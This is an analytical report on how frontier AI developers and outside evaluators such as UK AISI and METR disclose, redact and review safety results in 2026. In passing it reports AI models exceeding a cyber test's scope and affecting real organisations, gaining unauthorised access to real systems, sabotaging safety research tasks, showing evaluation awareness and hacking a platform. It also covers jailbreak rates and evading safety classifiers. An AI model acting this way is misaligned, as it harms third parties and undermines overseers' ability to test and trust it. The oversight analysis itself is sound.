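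In one such case, a cybersecurity test, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI published an incident report on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October alongside an independent report, closely analyses one of the nine transcripts and describes the other eight. It is unusual for both the tester and the developer to publish analyses of the same events.

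Preparing records for an outsider can also improve a company's own investigation. In July, Anthropic disclosed three other incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, which the company came across in August while assembling material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Nobody could publish or read that many records, so it is more realistic to have an outside evaluator check a well-chosen part of them.

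Results on models that the public cannot use are even scarcer, and the clearest examples come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic published a full system card for Claude Mythos Preview even though it had decided against general release and was giving the model only to partners in a defensive cybersecurity programme. Its August risk report includes notes on unreleased models, one identified only as "Model 2", and an appendix on how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of models. The public version of that report is redacted. OpenAI's cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 have chapters on internal deployment that cover similar topics, but OpenAI published them when it launched the models, after the internal use they describe.

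### Government testers and the dispute over UK access

UK AISI publishes some reports of its own, as it did in August, but other findings reach the public through the developer's card. In the card for Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic reported the institute's finding that the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. Anthropic decided how prominent this finding would be, and Simula objected that the company had placed it quietly beneath a reassuring headline.

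Anthropic launched the next model in the series, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September 2026 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, as Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. Similar bodies in the United States did get access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing*. The British government said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

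Anthropic had reason to be cautious about foreign access because the US government had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. But UK AISI was still able to test at least one new American model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the same week.

On 24 September, *Politico* gave a fuller explanation, reporting that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official also gave a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies". By then, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) had described British fears that Washington would become the only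 reviewer of frontier AI.

The UK government announced on 12 October that its institute would keep its early access to models. According to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The November card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on UK AISI's testing. The September card for Mythos 5.1 has none, so the public has no finding for that model comparable to the institute's finding about safety research for Mythos 5.

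The episode lasted about six weeks and affected few models, but it showed that UK AISI's access is fragile. Companies grant that access voluntarily, and another government interrupted it with a request.

### Human uplift studies

Uplift trials, which are controlled experiments comparing how people perform with and without a model, are the rarest evidence in these documents. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of seven developers, only Anthropic's entry lists one, on planning and acquiring biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues considered such trials valuable but warned that their value may be limited if outsiders cannot examine the method.

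Cards now contain more work with human participants, but much of it does not measure how much the model helps them. In the exercise for Mythos 5.2, 27 of 32 participants said that they could not have completed the task in the time allowed without the model. These are the participants' own guesses, and measuring the model's effect would require a comparison group working without it.

### Trackers that developers do not control

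Independent trackers fill part of the gap by giving the same test to many companies' models. The largest recent example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses. In early December 2026, the tracker had reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks. Its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse each covered 54 models, far more than any developer compares in a card.

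The tracker gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's biological safeguards, which was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Attackers can keep trying, which raises their overall chance of success. If every attempt had the same independent 2.9% chance, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are much harder to get through than others and a company may suspend an account after repeated failures. The single-attempt figure is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating the danger from a determined user.

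Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they do not end up in training data. Readers therefore have to trust the company's description of the test, as they do with a developer's description of a private benchmark.

These benchmarks are also narrower than developers' own evaluations. They measure how well safeguards hold and how agents behave, such as how often an agent cheats on an ordinary task. Measuring the dangerous knowledge behind the safeguards requires a helpful-only version of the model, and developers control access to those versions. The public therefore still depends mainly on the cards, and on the few outside groups that developers give access, for information about dangerous capabilities.

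## Why do developers withhold results and methods?

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company withholds some information relevant to its safety work because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive. Test makers also want to keep their questions out of training data, and contracts often give a developer a say over what outside testers publish. Short release schedules and fear of lawsuits may also contribute. Each of these reasons can explain some of the gaps in system cards, but most are poor reasons to leave out a pass mark, the score that would have changed the developer's decision.

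### Help to attackers and leaked questions

The security reason is strongest in biology and cybersecurity. A transcript in which a model corrects someone's plan for a pathogen could help someone else with a similar plan. OpenAI withheld the details of its exercise with pandemic experts and GPT-6.2 Astra for this reason. Information about safeguards can be dangerous too. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that testers who can examine a safety classifier may learn its weak points and how to get around it, knowledge that would help an attacker if it leaked.

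The danger of a subject such as biological weapons doesn't justify withholding a study's design, because an attacker learns nothing useful from the number of experts on a panel, the width of a confidence interval or the tools that a comparison group used. METR (2026) checked the five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that only one was for public safety. Anthropic had labelled the other four as protecting intellectual property. A report on biological weapons would probably have a larger share of safety redactions.

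Another reason to withhold questions is that leaked ones can end up in training data and inflate scores. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason. It also applies to answers and to full transcripts, which usually include the questions. It doesn't apply to the number of questions, the experts' average score or the pass mark, because training on those figures wouldn't help a model answer the questions. Anthropic already publishes a pass mark of 0.80 for its long virology tasks. The reason also stops applying once a developer retires a test, although the questions may still be too dangerous to publish.

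### Commercial secrets

Anthropic cites compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive information. A full account of a test can reveal some of this. If a developer describes exactly how it got the best performance from a model, a rival can copy the technique. Charnock and colleagues add that a tester who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out its size and parts of its architecture.

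Commercial secrecy is a better reason for withholding evidence about AI research than evidence about weapons. The best evidence of how fast a company's AI research is going consists largely of the company's secrets. A rival would gain much less from knowing how many biologists rated a model's advice about weapons, or what rating would have worried the developer.

Developers can also withhold research for safety reasons. A developer that thinks AI is advancing too fast has a reason not to publish methods that would speed up other developers. Withholding those methods also protects its lead, so an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed.

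### METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic

METR's assessment of November 2026, which tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, had this problem throughout. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's own list of the data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measurements from the main stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

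METR could publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. It could also publish an analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

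Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help its competitors develop AI faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing their content. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

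METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from the same data, so even a competent evaluator's summary can't fully replace the original. METR had also observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, a finding that matters a great deal for forecasts. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check that finding.

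Anthropic's August risk report shows how withholding details can hide uncertainty from readers. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was treating a doubling as a warning sign, so a reader would have concluded that the company had not reached it. Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the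 early warning threshold.

In this case the public knew the pass mark but not how close Anthropic was to it. Commercial secrecy is a weak excuse, because Anthropic could have written "about two", as METR suggested, without revealing anything about how it trains models.

### What contracts let outside testers publish

An evaluator usually has to sign a contract to get confidential access, and the contract may let the developer approve, edit or block the report. The terms vary across METR's published reviews. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a standard nondisclosure agreement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic announced new terms on 15 October, and *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні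 співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes what the company can still remove.

| METR's work | Date | The developer's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it |
| Review of the misalignment section | October 2026 | Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part |
| Terms for METR's team inside Anthropic | Announced October 2026 | No veto; Anthropic can redact only narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly criticise the redactions |
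| Assessment of research acceleration | November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose this and say whether its findings depended on it |

METR published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about three weeks before Anthropic announced the new terms.

A developer can have the right to edit a report without changing its findings. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing from their review, and that they made only minor changes after Anthropic commented on it. Sato, who works at METR, listed what was missing from METR's earlier report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that these omissions didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and thought OpenAI's review was reasonable because METR had not intended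 the report as formal oversight.

A developer's veto can influence a report even if the developer never edits it, because an evaluator who expects an objection may write more cautiously. Readers can't tell whether this has happened. Without a veto, the evaluator has less reason to be cautious, and the evaluator's right to criticise redactions gives the company more reason to avoid unreasonable ones.

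The October terms look much stricter on Anthropic than those for the November assessment. METR had started that assessment two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. Much will depend on how Anthropic interprets its categories, which include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. It isn't obvious whether an estimate of algorithmic progress counts as information about model architecture.

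Contracts explain omissions from outsiders' reports but not from a developer's own system card, because the company is free to publish its own results. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, it relied on OpenAI's assurance that there had been no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and did not verify this independently. OpenAI could have published the evidence for this assurance itself, whatever it had agreed with METR.

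### Release schedules and legal exposure

Charnock and colleagues note that longer evaluations take up a developer's staff time and could interfere with release schedules. Time pressure may also affect the write-up. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra only four days before release, which left OpenAI little time to respond in detail. Evaluators have similar limits. METR published an appendix on the methods of its investigation into OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but left out its prompts and code. Cotra of METR says such reports can't be fully transparent, partly because of limited capacity and redactions.

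Time pressure is a good explanation for publishing few details on launch day. It is a weaker explanation if the details are still missing three months later, since a developer can update a card. It is weakest for a missing pass mark, because a developer that chose the mark before testing could report it in one sentence.

Legal exposure is the most speculative reason, because it is inferred from companies' behavior rather than their statements. OpenAI's legal team had to approve METR's report, and Anthropic reserved the right to remove legally privileged material. Both are ordinary precautions, so they are weak evidence that fear of lawsuits determines what either company publishes.

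Developers still have an incentive to leave out pass marks. If a developer writes that it will not release a model above a certain score and then releases one, a regulator or claimant can use the document against it. California's requirement that large developers comply with their published frameworks makes an exact promise riskier than a vague one. This risk could explain missing pass marks better than the other reasons do, but it doesn't justify leaving them out, because a pass mark is meant to let others hold the developer to it. The risk also doesn't always stop developers from publishing numbers, since Anthropic published a numerical warning sign for AI research.

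### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator's independence matters more when readers can't see the evidence. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments from other sources over the previous six months.

An evaluator can have conflicts of interest even when its funding is independent. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this and, although its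 funding came from elsewhere, it had no power to make Anthropic continue the check.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture has a more direct conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture will place staff inside Anthropic to attack its newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Stanciuc adds that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or must report.

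Anthropic wrote that a shared fund or government should pay for the evaluations, and that it was paying because neither source of funding existed yet. Its October statement requires evaluators to be independent and hold no equity in the company they assess. Accenture's evaluators could still do honest and useful work, but readers have little reason to accept their judgement on trust when Accenture is both paid by Anthropic and one of its main customers. With pooled funding, Anthropic would no longer pay Accenture directly, although the evaluators would still need Anthropic's permission for access.

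### Partial disclosure and closer access

Developers can reduce the harm from secrecy without publishing everything, for example by marking each redaction and giving a reason for it. Anthropic did this for all five redactions in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the redacted passages and found the reasons largely appropriate, though one passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive.

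A report with no marked redactions can be harder to check than one with several, because redactions show only where the developer cut text, not what evidence it never included. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covered Anthropic's February risk report, which had no specific redactions for METR to comment on but relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see.

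A developer can also give a fuller version of its report to a few people, as the STREAM standard recommends for dangerous details. These readers can catch mistakes. METR (2026) had additional non-public material when it reviewed the February report, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged that the evidence in the report was not enough to show it.

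METR used a similar method with several companies at once. In posts collected in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR shared.

Agreeing on who else should see a full version is harder. In November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's acceleration assessment. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report, which would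 take the decision away from Anthropic.

Outside testers could also get more access to the models themselves. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | See some of the model's internal workings | Substantial | A significant rise in capability |
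| AL3 | Examine all its internal workings and train it further | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

Testers with more access to a model can find abilities that an ordinary conversation with it would miss. But careless or dishonest testers would also have more to leak, and someone who works with several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms. They also suggest software that lets testers analyse a model without giving them its weights.

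The fear of leaks has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May in a failed attempt to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

Anthropic's October arrangement goes further by putting evaluators inside the company. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues. An evaluator inside the company can find evidence that an outsider would not know to request. Outsiders still cannot repeat a test if the developer has redacted the method. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy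 chief at Hugging Face, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators placing examiners in large banks. But bank examiners work for a public authority and apply existing rules, while METR's team has no such rules to apply and can stay only as long as Anthropic agrees.

### Can standards develop from private judgement?

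In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that closer access won't be enough if the evidence stays private. She thinks durably reducing the risk of loss of control, in which AI systems escape or undermine human authority, will probably require technical standards that apply to every company. Writing those standards requires knowing first how large the risk is now, what each company does about it and how well those measures work. Companies' current claims are too vague for anyone to verify, so Cotra thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

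Companies need details of one another's methods before they can try them on their own models. Competitors find it hard to share these details privately, for social and legal reasons, so they learn mostly from what others publish. Publication also brings in scientists outside the companies, who might accept a different balance between safety and speed because they could be harmed by a catastrophe but stand to gain much less from faster development. Finally, published evidence lets people judge the evaluator, since those who see only a verdict may be unable to tell a careful investigation from a lenient one.

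Anthropic accepts part of this argument. White conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off the company is still assessing. In a post that Brinsa cites, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar concession but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The company's alternative is to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

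That reply gives some reason to withhold how a company trains its models, since a standard is of little use if the evidence behind it speeds up the race it was meant to make safer. It is a much weaker reason to withhold how a company monitors its models, how often the monitoring fails and what result would make the company stop. Other companies would need these details to copy a safeguard or agree on a minimum. Some of them could help a model or an attacker evade the monitoring, but a developer can remove those passages, mark the gaps and let an evaluator check what was removed.

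## What have outside reviewers asked developers to change?

Outside reviewers have mostly asked developers to improve their tests and to provide the rule for reaching a verdict from the results. The best-documented case is gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI released publicly in August 2025. OpenAI tested how dangerous malicious users could make the larger model, invited outsiders to criticise its method, and published its response to their recommendations.

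### Testing a model that anyone can retrain

Once a company publishes a model's weights, users can run their own copies, so the company can no longer screen conversations, suspend accounts or fix weaknesses. Anyone with the skill and computing power can also train a copy further to stop it from refusing requests or to make it better at a dangerous task.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticised other developers of open-weight models for reporting only how often the released version refuses unsafe requests, since an attacker would use a modified version. In their own tests, the released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long written questions about biology because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored above the human experts.

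The OpenAI researchers therefore tried to build the most dangerous version they could. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They made one version that no longer refused requests and trained others to perform as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They kept these versions private and published only a general account of the method. They left out AI research, the third field in OpenAI's framework, because gpt-oss was not close to the High threshold in that field.

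The researchers made three comparisons, each for a different purpose.

| Compared with | What the comparison could show | Result for the retrained gpt-oss in biology |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, in a version that did not refuse | Whether gpt-oss was more capable than a model OpenAI had already placed below High | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the other three; about equal on average in SecureBio's tests |
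| DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking | Whether gpt-oss added to what anyone could already download | Clearly better on one of OpenAI's tests, and level or slightly ahead on the others |
| Human experts | Whether gpt-oss had reached expert level | Above the experts on long written questions, below them at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols |

The retrained model did worse than o3 in cybersecurity, too. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. This finding contributed to its decision to release the model.

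The researchers did not retrain the rival models, so they compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with rivals that an attacker could have improved. This probably made the marginal risk look larger than it was, which supports their conclusion. But a conclusion about marginal risk holds only for a single release. The next developer can use gpt-oss as its baseline, and small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any release failing the comparison.

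If OpenAI was wrong to place o3 below High, the comparison with o3 could have led it to misjudge gpt-oss as well. The biology evidence also came from automated tests, whereas the High threshold concerns how much a model helps novices.

Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI also roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources, a precaution that an attacker can't simply switch off. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained without this reduction. Halving the data therefore had little visible effect, though a stricter filter might have more.

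*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* later appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The abstract of the conference version no longer mentions the release decision, and instead concludes that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is "limited". That conclusion does not establish how much new harm would have been too much. Wallace and colleagues left the final judgement about the risk to OpenAI's wider decision process.

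### METR's seventeen recommendations

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review the method. It accepted only recommendations for better elicitation or additional tests that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or the possibility of a biology start-up retraining the model heavily and then publishing the result.

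The limit of 14 business days affected what reviewers could usefully ask OpenAI to do. An experiment with human participants, for example, can take several weeks, so it would have been hard to complete in time.

OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini. After meeting with OpenAI's researchers, METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR counted eight.

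| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |

The two counts may differ because METR considered one urgent request only partly met. OpenAI gave METR its reasons for declining the other recommendations and described its choices in the gpt-oss model card. OpenAI was more willing to improve its existing tests than to add new ones, which is unsurprising given the deadline.

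Several of METR's requests concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all four of OpenAI's biology tests except ProtocolQA, so METR thought this test could be especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. If it was faulty, or if OpenAI had not trained gpt-oss hard enough for it, the classification could be wrong.

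METR asked for further checks on the test. An earlier version had overstated how well models did, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. OpenAI also added training data closer to the test, which should have made the retrained gpt-oss a better stand-in for an attacker's version, but the retrained model still did worse than the experts.

OpenAI met three other urgent requests by describing the attacker it had in mind, separating refusals from lack of ability, and testing whether more computing power at the time of answering would raise scores. To test this, it had several copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, which did not help. METR counted the last request as met but noted that OpenAI had provided such results for only one evaluation.

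### What would count as "High"?

METR's remaining urgent request was that OpenAI give clear criteria for classifying a model as High, such as which expert baselines the model would have to beat. METR was judging only whether the criteria were clear, not whether they were correct.

OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process" that draws on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. It also said ProtocolQA measures error detection, which its other tests do not cover. METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, and OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them, and METR recorded the request as partially addressed.

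Pre-registering a threshold means fixing it before seeing the results, so that the developer can't adjust it to fit them. This may help OpenAI's staff even if the threshold is secret, but it doesn't help outsiders, because they can't check what the threshold was or whether it changed.

The fault in ProtocolQA supports OpenAI's holistic process, because a fixed rule might have led to a wrong conclusion from a faulty score. But OpenAI could publish a threshold and still depart from it if it explained why.

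METR thinks a developer should ideally publish its thresholds and not change them for each new model. It accepts that this is difficult when new tests replace old ones. As a compromise, it suggests that the developer could update the thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them. Showing them to a reviewer in confidence would be enough to prove they existed in advance.

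The criteria mattered more than usual for gpt-oss because OpenAI could not withdraw the weights after releasing them. The disagreement also affected METR's public account, which OpenAI had the right to approve. In discussing this request, METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison, and METR did so and reported that its conclusions had not changed.

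### Reviews that led to revised arguments

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic dealt mainly with written arguments about risk, so most of the criticism was about whether the evidence supported their conclusions.

In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about evaluation awareness, which it thought might weaken Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR reviewed the 11 February version, then received a revised document from Anthropic on 3 March and reviewed that too.

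METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February report. METR then published an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and promised a further review if the published changes materially affected its opinion.

These exchanges give reviewers real influence over the text, and a corrected argument is easier for others to judge. But a developer can answer such criticism by changing only the text. If METR says that the evidence for "very low" risk is too weak, the company can collect more evidence or state the conclusion less confidently, neither of which makes the model safer, or it can reduce the risk.

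Reviewers have also asked for better access. In June, before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model had completed in METR's earlier evaluations, so METR could not use the tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

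Anthropic gave METR more information for Mythos 5.1 in September, and in October it let METR staff work inside the company. METR's requests may have contributed to these changes, but Anthropic also had other reasons, including incidents during cybersecurity tests that summer.

### A low risk with weak evidence

In its second risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for two of four kinds of risk, though neither went above "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The two were misalignment and help with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic revised its earlier weapons rating after finding that its classifiers had had a gap for eleven months. It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had saturated the best task-based tests.

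In October, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed the section on misalignment. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

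Anthropic's argument helps to explain this criticism. The company considered it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that it did not know about. If they did, it thought its protections were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claims that such misalignment is absent and that the models lack the skill to act on it unnoticed.

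The first of these is hard to establish. Anthropic relied on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it tried to produce misaligned models, an analysis of its training methods, and its alignment tests. Cotra points out that good results on alignment tests are hard to interpret, because training may simply have taught the models to do well on them.

The remaining claim, about limited skill, may well have been true of the models of July 2026, but it becomes less reliable as models become more capable. A developer that wants to call a much stronger model low-risk will need better evidence about its safeguards or its alignment, the areas where METR found the report weakest.

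Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would assume.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own warning threshold?

In its November review, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was low, but thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

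Anthropic had updated this threshold since its previous risk report. The version that took effect in July has two conditions (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' overall capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is the automation of research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

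Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, and that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic's August statement thus compared the present with a hypothetical present in which the company had no AI, whereas the threshold compares the present with the past.

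The two measures can differ. Suppose research is getting harder, so that without AI the company would now make progress at only 0.75 times its old pace. If AI doubles the speed of the work, actual progress is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 times the old pace. The company could then truthfully report a doubling on the first measure but not on the second. If growing computing power was speeding up progress by itself, the second measure would be higher than the first.

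METR's assessment used the historical comparison and gave a best estimate of about two, almost exactly the threshold. The estimate is uncertain enough that small choices can decide whether the threshold is met. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the added speed, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.8. That is too little if AI must account for the entire doubling, but enough if the pace has doubled and AI is plausibly the main reason. The second reading seems closer to the wording Cotra gives.

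The verdict also depends on which models the evaluator can see. Mowshowitz notes that the estimated acceleration on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when METR included recent internal models. An outsider with data only on released models would have had less reason to suspect that Anthropic was near the threshold. Mowshowitz also cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a smaller speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

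Anthropic changed its position within days, stating in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. The next day Cotra wrote that, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold. She was giving a personal view and had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted report.

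In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because an expected doubling is enough to meet the threshold. The announcement settled whether Anthropic was over the threshold in November, but Anthropic conceded nothing about July.

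METR's review may have influenced the change, because Anthropic had the right to redact it and so knew its contents before publication. But the company was already warning investors that it might soon meet the threshold, so it could have reached the same conclusion on its own.

The date matters because the threshold is meant to give early warning. If the models of 15 July had already crossed it, the announcement came almost four months late. At double the earlier pace, models would have made as much progress in that time as they previously made in nearly eight months.

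### How often do companies act on outside findings?

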